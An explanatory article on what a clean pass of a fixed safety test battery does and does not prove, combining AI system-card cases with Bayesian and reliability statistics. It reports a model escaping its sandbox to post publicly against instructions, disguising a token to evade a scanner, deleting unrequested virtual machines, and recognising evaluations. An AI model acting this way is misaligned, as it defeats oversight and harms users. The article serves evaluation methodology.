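# What passing a fixed set of safety tests does and does not establish about a hazard

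## What a battery of safety tests is, and what a pass is claimed to show

Safety testing means putting a system through chosen trials, usually before people rely on it, to find out whether it can cause harm. Engineers test brakes this way, toxicologists test chemicals, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test their models before release. Testers often fix the tests and the rule for passing in advance. A system can pass because it lacks the fault or because the tests missed it, and the result alone does not show which.

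*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that can work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model showed faults that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured.

In one incident, OpenAI had a model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat program. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, under which entrants propose their changes publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. It was running in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should have blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one found a vulnerability in the sandbox after an hour and made the public submission.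 OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen it and went on to use the method.

In another incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and joined them only while the program was running. It told the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

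OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on these incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. OpenAI said its earlier evaluations missed the problem because tests for models that work in short bursts can overlook what a persistent model does, since each step may look acceptable when the whole sequence does not.

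This case supports only the claim that a developer with an established set of tests learned of serious faults by other means. It does not document a clean pass followed by a failure, because OpenAI did not name the evaluations or publish the model's scores on them. The sandbox escape happened during an evaluation, but that evaluation measured research skill.

### Hazard, risk and harm

A hazard is a property of a system that can lead to harm, whether or not it has done so yet. Harm is the injury or loss itself. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so it depends on the surroundings as well as the system. Worn brake pads are a hazard, and a leg broken in a collision they cause is a harm. With the same worn pads, the risk is close to zero for a car that stays in its garage and considerable for one that a family drives over a mountain pass every weekend.

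The hazard with OpenAI's long-running model was a tendency to work around restrictions to finish a task. An unwanted public submission was a mild harm, but the same tendency could cause worse harm if the sandbox gave access to something more sensitive than a coding contest.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, distinguished sharply between hazard and incident when he commented on the case. He praised OpenAI for pausing and for publishing, but objected that the repairs mostly dealt with the failures it had seen and left the tendency in place. In his view, a model that searches for a way out of its sandbox has already gone wrong, even if it finds none. The repairs may have gone deeper than he thought, since OpenAI retrained the model as well as monitoring it, but his point still bears on how to build a test. The earlier models that gave up would have passed a test that counts escapes,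 though some of them might have failed one that counts attempts.

### The vocabulary of testing

The terms below come with an example from a yearly car inspection. The percentages in it are invented.

| Term | Meaning | In the car inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | A procedure with a stated criterion for failure | Measure the braking force on rollers |
| Battery | A fixed set of tests with a rule for deciding whether a system passes the whole set | Brakes, lights, tyres and steering |
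| Pass rule | The rule that turns the separate results into one verdict | One failed item fails the car |
| Clean result | A test or battery in which the testers observed no failure | A certificate that lists no defects |
| Sensitivity | The probability that a test fails a system that has the hazard | Of 100 cars with worn brakes, the brake test fails 90, so 90% |
| Specificity | The probability that a test passes a system that lacks the hazard | Of 100 cars with sound brakes, the brake test passes 95, so 95% |
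| Likelihood ratio of a pass | The probability of passing if the hazard is present, divided by the probability of passing if it is absent | 10% divided by 95%, or about 0.11 |

The likelihood ratio of a pass is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. In the example, a car with sound brakes is about nine and a half times as likely to pass as a car with worn ones, so a pass is decent evidence of sound brakes. The closer the ratio is to 1, the weaker the evidence from a pass. At exactly 1, cars with worn brakes pass as often as cars with sound ones, so the certificate provides no evidence about the brakes.

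AI developers' batteries have the same parts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested the flagship model it released that September. One test uses a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model past its refusals, and OpenAI reports the share that the model resisted. Another gives an attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withholds unsafe help in all n. The second pass rule is much harsher, because a model that resists nearly every attack has a good average but can still do badly when a single lapse counts as failure. For Astra, OpenAI also introduced tests it calls blocking evaluations, which can keep a model from wider use inside the company.

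### Four claims that rest on a pass

People use the same pass to support claims of very different strength, and readers often have to read carefully to tell which claim a writer is making.

The strongest claim is that the system cannot do X. Researchers call the case for it an inability argument. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a paper on structured arguments for safety, describes two ways to make one: test the dangerous action itself, or show that the model lacks some skill the action requires. Both assume that the model performed as well as it could in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, reports that in cybersecurity testing Sol and Terra "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". This describes what happened in the tests. Concluding that the models cannot carry out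 such attacks is a further and doubtful step, because a model may underperform, and its results then show only a lower bound on its ability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes this argument against a similar claim by Google DeepMind.

A more modest claim is that the system does X less often than some rate. People who make this claim have usually conceded that X happens. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with Sol would violate its harassment policy. It took past conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. A rate has to be read together with the population it describes, which here is ChatGPT conversations without images, from users who let OpenAI use their data. The figure would not carry over to Sol working for hours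 as a coding agent, which OpenAI simulated separately. The number of violations also depends on the number of turns, and at this rate ten million turns would contain about 860.

Developers also claim that a system is safer than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, adds a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Sol, tested without its public safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%. OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best keeps to what people intend.

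Comparisons between models are easier to support than absolute claims, because a test that is too easy is usually too easy for both models. The exception is a defect that affects one model more than the other, as when only the newer one recognises the test. But a comparison does not establish how often a model misbehaves, and a model can improve greatly on a bad predecessor and still be bad. Conversely, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, but it judged the absolute rate to be low.

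Finally, a developer may claim that the system is safe enough to use with given safeguards. This can be true even when the hazard is fully present. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and argued that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies could not establish that their models were unable to give such help, so they claimed instead that the models were safe enough with safeguards. That change is legitimate, but it means the safeguards need testing, because the claim depends on them. Calling a system safe "enough" also requires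 a judgement about how much loss is tolerable, which no test provides.

### Why a failure proves more than a pass

On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI amended it to state that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. This is because one observed failure proves that a system can fail, whereas the claim that it cannot fail covers every situation, including all those nobody has tried.

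After the release of GPT-5.6, two developers complained that it had irreversibly deleted their files. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI confirmed "a handful" of cases in which the model, running with full access and no sandbox, tried to overwrite a variable that points to the user's home directory and wiped the directory instead. OpenAI stressed that such cases were rare, but even one is enough to show that the model can delete a user's files by mistake.

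Passing every test does not prove that a system never does some hazardous thing X, for two reasons, and more testing helps with only one of them. That one is chance. If a system does X with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials, the probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and ten trials, that is about 90%, so a system with the hazard would usually pass. More trials lower this probability, but no finite number reduces it to zero.

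Testers can only try the situations they have thought of. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. Testing more requests in plain English would not have revealed this. The same document concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, adds that test sets may omit whole categories of risk because no one has thought of them.

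The asymmetry has limits on both sides. An observed failure proves something only if it is real, and graders make mistakes. OpenAI warns that the automatic judge it uses for fabricated facts has low precision, which means that a good share of its flags are false alarms. Even a real failure shows only that X can happen under the conditions of that trial. It is also sometimes possible to show from a system's design, without relying on passed tests, that it cannot do X. For example, an agent whose account has no permission to delete files will not delete any, however it behaves. But this argument is only as good as the restriction, and OpenAI's long-running model found a vulnerability in its sandbox within an hour.

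### The premises behind "it passed, so the hazard is absent"

The inference from a pass is that if the system had the hazard, it would have failed the battery, and since it did not fail, it does not have the hazard. This argument is valid, and in most cases nobody disputes that the system passed. The doubt is all about the first premise, that a system with the hazard would have failed, which combines at least six assumptions.

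1. There were enough trials that a system with the hazard would almost certainly have failed one. Rare failures need many trials. (Check: calculating how much a clean result is worth.)
2. The tests were able to bring the hazard out. GPT-4 at first appeared incapable of playing Minecraft, CeSIA recalls, and then played it effectively once researchers had given it suitable supporting software. (Check: whether the tests could have found the hazard.)
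3. The tests do not all miss the hazard for the same reason. If they do, four passes are worth little more than one. (Check: combining the results of several tests.)
4. The conditions of use, meaning the tasks, users, tools, durations and surroundings in which the system will operate, resemble the conditions of the tests. OpenAI's long-running model worked over far longer stretches than evaluations for earlier models had in view. (Check: comparing the test conditions with the conditions of use.)
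5. The system behaved under test as it would have behaved otherwise. Apollo Research, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Astra showed more awareness of being in an evaluation, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were no substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, as the publication Transformer reported. (Check: whether being tested changed the behaviour.)
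6. Nobody fitted the system to these particular tests. Training against a test can remove the failures on it and leave the hazard, although OpenAI reported that improvement on the tests it built from its own incidents did carry over to safer behaviour in use. (Check: whether the system was fitted to the tests.)

Any one of these six assumptions can be false while the others hold. The assumption about behaviour under test has become harder to accept. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Even if all six assumptions hold, the "if" sentence is only very probably true, so some chance remains that the hazard is present. Whether that chance is small enough to accept depends on what is at stake. The last check, on what to say and do after a pass, covers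 that question.

### The opposite error

A pass can be evidence of safety without proving it. It is evidence whenever a safe system is more likely to pass than a hazardous one, which means the likelihood ratio of a pass (hazardous to safe) is below 1. The car inspection misses one worn set of brakes in ten, but a buyer still has good reason to pay less for a car that failed it than for one that passed.

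A pass shows nothing only if the ratio is 1, meaning that systems with the hazard are as likely to pass as systems without it. There is sometimes reason to believe this. Apollo came close to this conclusion about its own tests of Astra, based on evidence about those particular tests and that model. The general point that tests are imperfect is not evidence that the ratio is 1.

Some direct evidence also suggests that testing before release can track what happens afterwards. OpenAI compared its simulation of GPT-5.5 with real GPT-5.5 traffic. The simulated and actual rates differed by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and by a factor of 1.5 for misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT. The comparison wasn't independent, and the larger errors for disallowed content fell mostly in the rarer categories, which matters because safety assessors often care most about rare events. Still, the rates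 would be unlikely to match this closely if the simulation carried no information about real use.

### An invented agent with fixed numbers

Suppose a company is considering an AI agent, a model that can run commands and change files without a person approving every step. The hazard is that the agent may delete data outside its task.

The made-up agent illustrates a real hazard. While monitoring its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI recorded a case in which a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (simulated computers on a shared server). Sol could not find machines with the specified names where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost.

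For the invented agent, the following holds throughout:

- Before any testing, the probability that the agent has the hazard is 20%.
- An agent with the hazard deletes data outside its task in 1% of comparable situations.
- The battery consists of four tests of 130 trials each, 520 trials in all, and an agent passes only if it deletes nothing outside its task in any of them.
- The agent passes, with no failures in 520 trials.
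- A safe agent always passes, so the specificity of the battery is 100%.

Real agents do not divide into a safe type and a type that errs 1% of the time, and real graders sometimes mark a safe system as failing. OpenAI's own evaluation of destructive actions plants user changes in the agent's workspace and checks whether the agent overwrites them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for avoidance and Sol scored 0.83, where 1 would be perfect, so neither result could be read as a sign that the hazard was absent.

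Because of the simplification about safe agents, a single trial in which the agent deleted anything outside its task would have raised the probability of the hazard from 20% to 100%. The agent deleted nothing outside its task in any of the 520 trials, which lowers the probability by an amount that depends on how likely an agent with the hazard was to do the same.

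## Calculating how much a clean result is worth

How far the invented agent's clean record should lower the 20% depends on the likelihood ratio of a pass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supplies the arithmetic. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that the hazard is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

odds after the pass = odds before the pass × likelihood ratio of the pass

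A probability of 20% is odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. Since a safe agent always passes, the likelihood ratio is the chance that a hazardous agent passes all 520 trials. If the error rate is 1% and the trials are independent, that chance is 0.99^520, or about 0.0054. The new odds are 0.25 × 0.0054 = 0.0013. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, here 0.13%.

Updating after each of the four tests gives the same answer. A hazardous agent passes a 130-trial test 27% of the time, so each pass multiplies the odds of the hazard by 0.27. The probability of the hazard falls from 20% to 6.3%, then to 1.8%, 0.49% and finally 0.13%.

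Most of this drop depends on the assumption that a hazardous agent deletes data in 1% of situations. If it does so in only 0.1%, it passes the battery 59% of the time, and a clean result lowers the probability that the agent is hazardous only to 13%. The table below repeats the calculation for other rates. Its last column multiplies the probability that the agent is hazardous by the number of deletions a hazardous agent would cause in the next 100,000 comparable situations.

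| How often a hazardous agent deletes data | Chance that it passes all 520 trials | Probability of the hazard after the pass | Expected deletions in the next 100,000 situations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.13% | 1.3 |
| 0.5% | 7.4% | 1.8% | 9 |
| 0.2% | 35% | 8.1% | 16 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 13% | 13 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 19% | 2 |

Expected damage is highest near a rate of 0.2%, or one deletion in 500 situations. An agent that errs more often would probably have failed the battery, and one that errs much less often does little damage even if it passes. After a clean run of n trials, the most worrying error rates are generally those near 1/n.

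### A bound that needs no prior

Testers seldom know how often a hazardous system would fail, and they may not agree on a prior either. They can still ask which failure rates the clean result makes implausible. Setting the chance of a clean result at failure rate p, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the agent passes all 520 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. At any higher rate, the agent would have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least once.

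Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to medical readers in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report complication rates of zero, provided that n is above 30. A surgeon with 50 operations and no deaths has an upper bound of 6% on the death rate, which would be very high for most operations.

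The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound. It is not the probability that this agent's rate is below 0.57%, because calculating that probability requires a prior. A flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, happens to give almost the same number. But it implies a 50% chance that the rate is above 50%, which hardly anyone would believe of an agent that a company is considering using. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends building real information into the prior, partly because different supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting advice.

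The same paper warns against using the 95% bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations. For the invented agent, the bound would mean 570 deletions in 100,000 situations, while the expected number in the table never exceeds about 16. If a company compared the 570 with an ordinary estimate of how many files its staff delete by mistake, it would be comparing a near-worst case with an average, and it might reject the safer option.

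Adding bounds together also produces an overly pessimistic total, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes as compounded pessimism. Suppose the four tests had covered four different kinds of damage, with 130 clean trials for each. The bound for each kind is 2.3%, and the four add up to 9.1%. If all four rates were that high, the chance of four clean tests would be 0.05^4, or about six in a million, which is a far stricter standard than the 5% intended.

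### Trials that resemble one another

All of this assumes that the trials are independent, but test writers rarely produce 520 unrelated situations. They more often write a few templates and vary the details. Suppose the agent's 520 tests come from 20 templates with 26 variants each. One template might ask the agent to free up disk space, with a different folder and different file names in each variant. An agent that handles one variant safely will probably handle the next one safely too, so the later variants add less information.

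Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With m = 26 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 6. Dividing the 520 trials by 6 gives an effective sample size of about 87. A hazardous agent that fails 1% of trials passes 87 independent trials about 42% of the time, and the probability of the hazard after the pass is then 9.5% instead of 0.13%.

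This correction is approximate. The design effect measures how much correlation increases the variance of an estimated failure rate, and a formula for variance need not give the right chance of seeing no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls the substitution a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from template to template. With the same average rate and correlation, that model gives the agent a pass chance of about 18% and a final probability of 4.3%. The shortcut is too pessimistic here because correlated failures cluster in a few bad templates. This clustering greatly increases the variance, but one failure in one bad template is enough to fail the agent.

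Whichever model one uses, correlation between test results makes a clean result weaker evidence of safety. In the extreme case, where all 26 variants of a template always give the same result, the battery is equivalent to 20 independent trials. A hazardous agent has an 82% chance of passing all of them, so a clean result lowers the probability of the hazard only to 17%.

Testers cannot estimate ρ from a clean result, because the results do not vary if every trial passed. They have to estimate it from other data, such as the results of an earlier model that failed some variants of the same templates, or assume a high value to be careful.

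Kaur uses a real disclosure, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, to show why the unit of counting matters. The card reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a reference refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic scored five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but counted failures by prompt. Users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the failure rate per response from the published figures.

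### The rate below which test sets stop helping

Kaur's paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a company's research group, about red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Kaur wants to calculate what a given safety benchmark can establish, rather than ask whether such benchmarks work. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and easy to check.

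Kaur compares two hypotheses about a system: that it fails at rate p, or that it fails at a lower rate rp. In most of the calculations r is 0.5, because a 50% reduction is, according to Kaur, what safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

For small p its logarithm is about −np(1 − r), by the same approximation that gives the rule of three. If a tester wants the clean result to multiply the odds of the higher rate by τ or less, the number of trials has to be at least about −ln τ / (p(1 − r)). The exact version of the formula reproduces the sample sizes that Kaur reports:

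| What a clean result should achieve | Rate 1% | Rate 0.1% | Rate 0.01% | Rate 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave a system at this rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

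Every tenfold drop in the rate requires ten times as many trials. The invented agent's safe version never fails, so r is zero and cutting the odds takes only about half as many trials as the table gives. For a 1% hazard, cutting the odds to a hundredth of their starting value would take 459 trials, compared with Kaur's 915.

Solving the formula for the failure rate shows that, with at most N trials, a clean result cannot reach the threshold τ if the rate is below about −ln τ / (N(1 − r)). With N at 100,000 and a threshold of only halving the odds, this minimum rate is 0.0014%, or one failure in about 72,000 trials. Kaur concludes that for harms rarer than this, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

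The boundary is approximate. A clean result still cuts the odds of a rate just below it by almost half, and 100,000 trials is Kaur's assumption about what is affordable. OpenAI's simulation for Astra already included more than 54,000 coding tasks. If each trial cost a tenth as much, the boundary would be ten times lower.

Kaur also compared eight public test suites, ranging from 250 to 2,100 items, with these requirements. Seven have the 299 items needed to give a system with a 1% harm rate less than a 5% chance of passing. None has the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% harm rate. AdvBench has 520 prompts, the same number as the invented battery, and would pass a system with a 0.1% harm rate 59% of the time. Kaur assumed these harm rates rather than measuring them, and one suite tests for needless refusals while another is a multiple-choice quiz. The comparison therefore covers only sample size and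 does not rank the suites.

Comparing two models takes even more data. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model. Testing both models on AdvBench would detect that drop 23% of the time.

Improving a test is often a more efficient way to get better evidence than writing more prompts. Kaur points out that p is the rate at which the test reveals the harm, so a stricter grader or a more skilled attacker can raise it. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of hazardous systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is hazardous to a ninth of what they were. A passive set of prompts with rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to cut the odds as much. These rates are invented, and real ones have to come from trying the procedure on systems known to have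 the hazard. The whole campaign counts as one trial, because an expert who adapts each of a hundred messages to the last reply has not made a hundred independent attempts.

### Comparing a clean sheet with a single failure

Kaur finds that a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure when the harm rate is 1% and the test has 520 prompts. This seems to contradict the earlier point that one failure proves more than any number of passes.

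One failure and zero failures in 520 trials both favour the lower failure rate. A system with a 1% rate fails 5.2 times on average, and one with a 0.5% rate fails 2.6 times, so either result is better than both rates predict. One failure divides the odds of the higher rate by about 7, and zero failures divide them by about 14. The factor of 1.4 is the ratio of the logarithms of 14 and 7. The finding is less surprising than it first appears, because it means only that zero failures look better than one.

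When a failure rate p is compared with half that rate, a single failure in this number of trials counts against the system only if p is below about 0.27%. It is stronger evidence than a clean result only if p is below about 0.13%. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54 and a clean result multiplies them by 0.77, so both are weak evidence.

The comparison also depends on the question. Kaur's calculation is about how often a system fails, and it assumes that even the acceptable system fails sometimes. When the question is whether a system can do something at all, Kaur agrees that a reproduced failure is far better evidence than any clean result.

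### How the cost of a missed hazard sets the standard

Someone still has to choose τ, and Kaur derives it from costs. Let L be the cost of releasing a hazardous system divided by the cost of needlessly holding back a safe one. Releasing the system is the cheaper choice when the odds of the hazard are at most 1/L. Since those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the pass, the ratio has to satisfy

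likelihood ratio of the pass ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a delay needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. According to the bottom row of Kaur's table, this takes 915 trials for a 1% rate and 92,097 for a 0.01% rate.

For the invented agent, we can also use the rule to calculate, from the result, the largest cost ratio at which release is still the better choice.

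| What one assumes about the 520 clean trials | Chance that a hazardous agent passes | Probability of the hazard afterwards | Release is the better choice if L is at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No testing took place | n/a | 20% | 4 |
| Rate 1%, independent trials | 0.5% | 0.13% | 740 |
| Rate 1%, 20 templates, beta-binomial model | 18% | 4.3% | 22 |
| Rate 1%, 20 templates, effective sample of 87 | 42% | 9.5% | 10 |
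| Rate 0.1%, independent trials | 59% | 13% | 7 |

If L is 100, the company should release the agent only under the assumptions in the second row. The two methods of handling correlation gave quite different probabilities, but they lead to the same decision.

Kaur's rule treats the loss from a missed hazard, L, as fixed, although an agent that errs less often also does less damage. If L is 100 for an agent that errs 1% of the time, it might be 10 for one that errs 0.1% of the time. That is still above the last row's limit of 7, so the company should still hold the agent back, but the margin is much smaller. The rule also leaves out a third option, running more trials first. With L at 10 and 0.1% as the error rate to worry about, 917 clean trials would have been enough to justify release.

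### The argument from life-critical software

Engineers who certify aircraft met the same problem decades ago, at far lower failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of ten billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years. By the rule of three, they would need 30 billion hours of testing without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement.

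Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined the shortcuts. In one, the reliability growth model, engineers remove bugs one at a time, record how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend to predict the rate after further repairs. In one program they studied, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six bugs, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The line reaches the required level after 23 bugs. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear, even if the trend held that far. Another shortcut was to run several separately written versions of the program and let them vote, which works only if the versions fail independently.

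More broadly, Butler and Finelli objected to extrapolation. Experiments can test a reliability model only where failures are common enough to observe, and the two saw little reason to expect a model that is accurate for those failures to be accurate for extremely rare ones.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar view the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They examined statistical testing, growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice, and concluded that even combined, these methods fell short of what some real applications required, often by several orders of magnitude. That left three honest options: to use such a system with limited confidence, not to use it, or to set a less demanding requirement and defend it as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

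Later readers often took Littlewood and Strigini to have set a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they replied that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for, and that fast, cheap computers had already changed it. They added that once trials are easy to run, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether the program that checks the answers detects wrong ones. AI developers are probably closer to this situation, since they can run an agent through a hundred thousand simulated tasks but have to rely on an automatic grader to detect what it did.

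### Using prior evidence

Evidence from before the tests, such as the quality of the design work or an analysis of the code, can reduce the amount of testing needed. An analyst using Bayes' rule can include this evidence in the prior, but experts find it hard to describe everything they believe about an unknown failure rate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011) ask the expert only for a claim and a level of confidence in it, for example 99% confidence that a safety system fails on fewer than one in 100,000 demands. The analyst then assumes the worst case consistent with that statement.

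If x is the expert's doubt and y is the claimed limit, the worst case puts the failure rate exactly at y when the claim is true and at 100% when it is false. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

x + y − xy

With x at 0.01 and y at 0.00001, the result is just over 1%. The expert was 99% sure that the failure rate was below one in 100,000, but the guaranteed figure is a thousand times higher, almost entirely because of the 1% doubt. Bishop and colleagues call this conservatism very unforgiving, at least until a long record without failures supplements the expert's belief.

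The invented agent shows how much such a record helps. Suppose the company's experts are 80% sure that the agent is safe but have no idea how often it would delete data if it were not. Before testing, the chance of a deletion in the next situation could be as high as 20%, because an unsafe agent might always delete data. After 520 clean independent trials, that possibility is ruled out, and the chance is highest, at 0.016%, if an unsafe agent would delete data in about 0.2% of situations. The rule of three gave 0.57% from the same trials, so including the experts' opinion lowers the figure by a factor of 35.

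All of that improvement depends on the 80% being justified. If the expert is too confident, that error carries into the result, and a new kind of AI system may have no track record to check the expert against. The calculation also assumes that the trials represent real use and that the grader catches every failure. Bishop and colleagues make both assumptions explicit in an example where a system handles 4,602 demands without failing, which supports 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000. Any doubt about the assumptions lowers that confidence by an amount that is harder to calculate.

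Their account of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the early 1990s, shows how prior evidence was used in a real decision. The plan required the software in the reactor's main protection system to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because there was a simpler backup system. The regulators accepted this weaker claim based on the development process and analysis of the code, and extensive testing after the licence was granted supported that claim. The engineers had solved the problem mainly by changing the safety argument so that the software didn't have to be as reliable.

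### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass/fail record omits how likely an agent was to fail. Two agents may both complete a trial without deleting anything, even though one had a 5% chance of deleting something and the other practically none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a group mostly at Anthropic, uses these probabilities to predict failures that no test has yet produced.

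A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it brings out the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate it by running the query many times. For one exact output, they can instead calculate the probability directly from the model, which takes much less computation. Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, and the risk in real use comes largely from the few with the highest.

To forecast the worst queries, Jones and colleagues transform each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions the highest scores will rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten points and extend it, for example from 1,000 test queries to the worst query expected among 100,000.

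The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the predicted probability for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true one in 86% of cases. Over all combinations of test size and deployment size, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

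For harms below Kaur's boundary, this method is a real alternative to a larger test set because it gets evidence from trials that all passed. But it replaces the missing trials with assumptions. The test queries have to come from the same distribution as real queries, and Jones and colleagues warn that attackers may change theirs in response to the model. The straight line also has to continue beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most three orders of magnitude, and deployed models handle billions of queries a day. They expect the method to extend that far, but Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, since nobody can test the line where it matters most.

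Measuring the probabilities for an agent may also take a lot of computation. Running each of the 520 situations a hundred times takes 52,000 runs, and a situation with a one-in-10,000 chance of a deletion would still usually show none. If the agent never has a chance to delete the wrong files in the battery, every elicitation probability is zero, so there is no line to extrapolate.

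## Checking that the tests could have found the hazard

The calculations for the invented agent assumed that a hazardous agent would wrongly delete something in 1% of the trials and that the grader would always notice. If the trials contain nothing that an agent might wrongly delete, or if the grader looks only in the folder that the agent was told to clean, a hazardous agent is as likely to pass as a safe one. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 1, so the probability of the hazard stays at 20% however many trials are run.

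The company can check a test by running it on an agent it knows to be hazardous. Suppose it does this with one of the four tests, and the agent fails 60% of the time. A safe agent always passes, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.4. Passing this test alone lowers the odds of the hazard from 0.25 to 0.10, and the probability from 20% to 9%.

The earlier calculation implied that a test of 130 trials has a sensitivity of 73%, and that an agent that passes has a 6.3% probability of being hazardous. The sensitivity could be lower than this for several reasons. If the hazardous agent gives up on 39 of the 130 tasks before it reaches any files, only 91 trials count, and an agent that errs 1% of the time fails at least one of 91 trials 60% of the time. A grader that overlooks three in ten deletions lowers the sensitivity by almost exactly the same amount.

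| Sensitivity of the test | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of the hazard after a pass |
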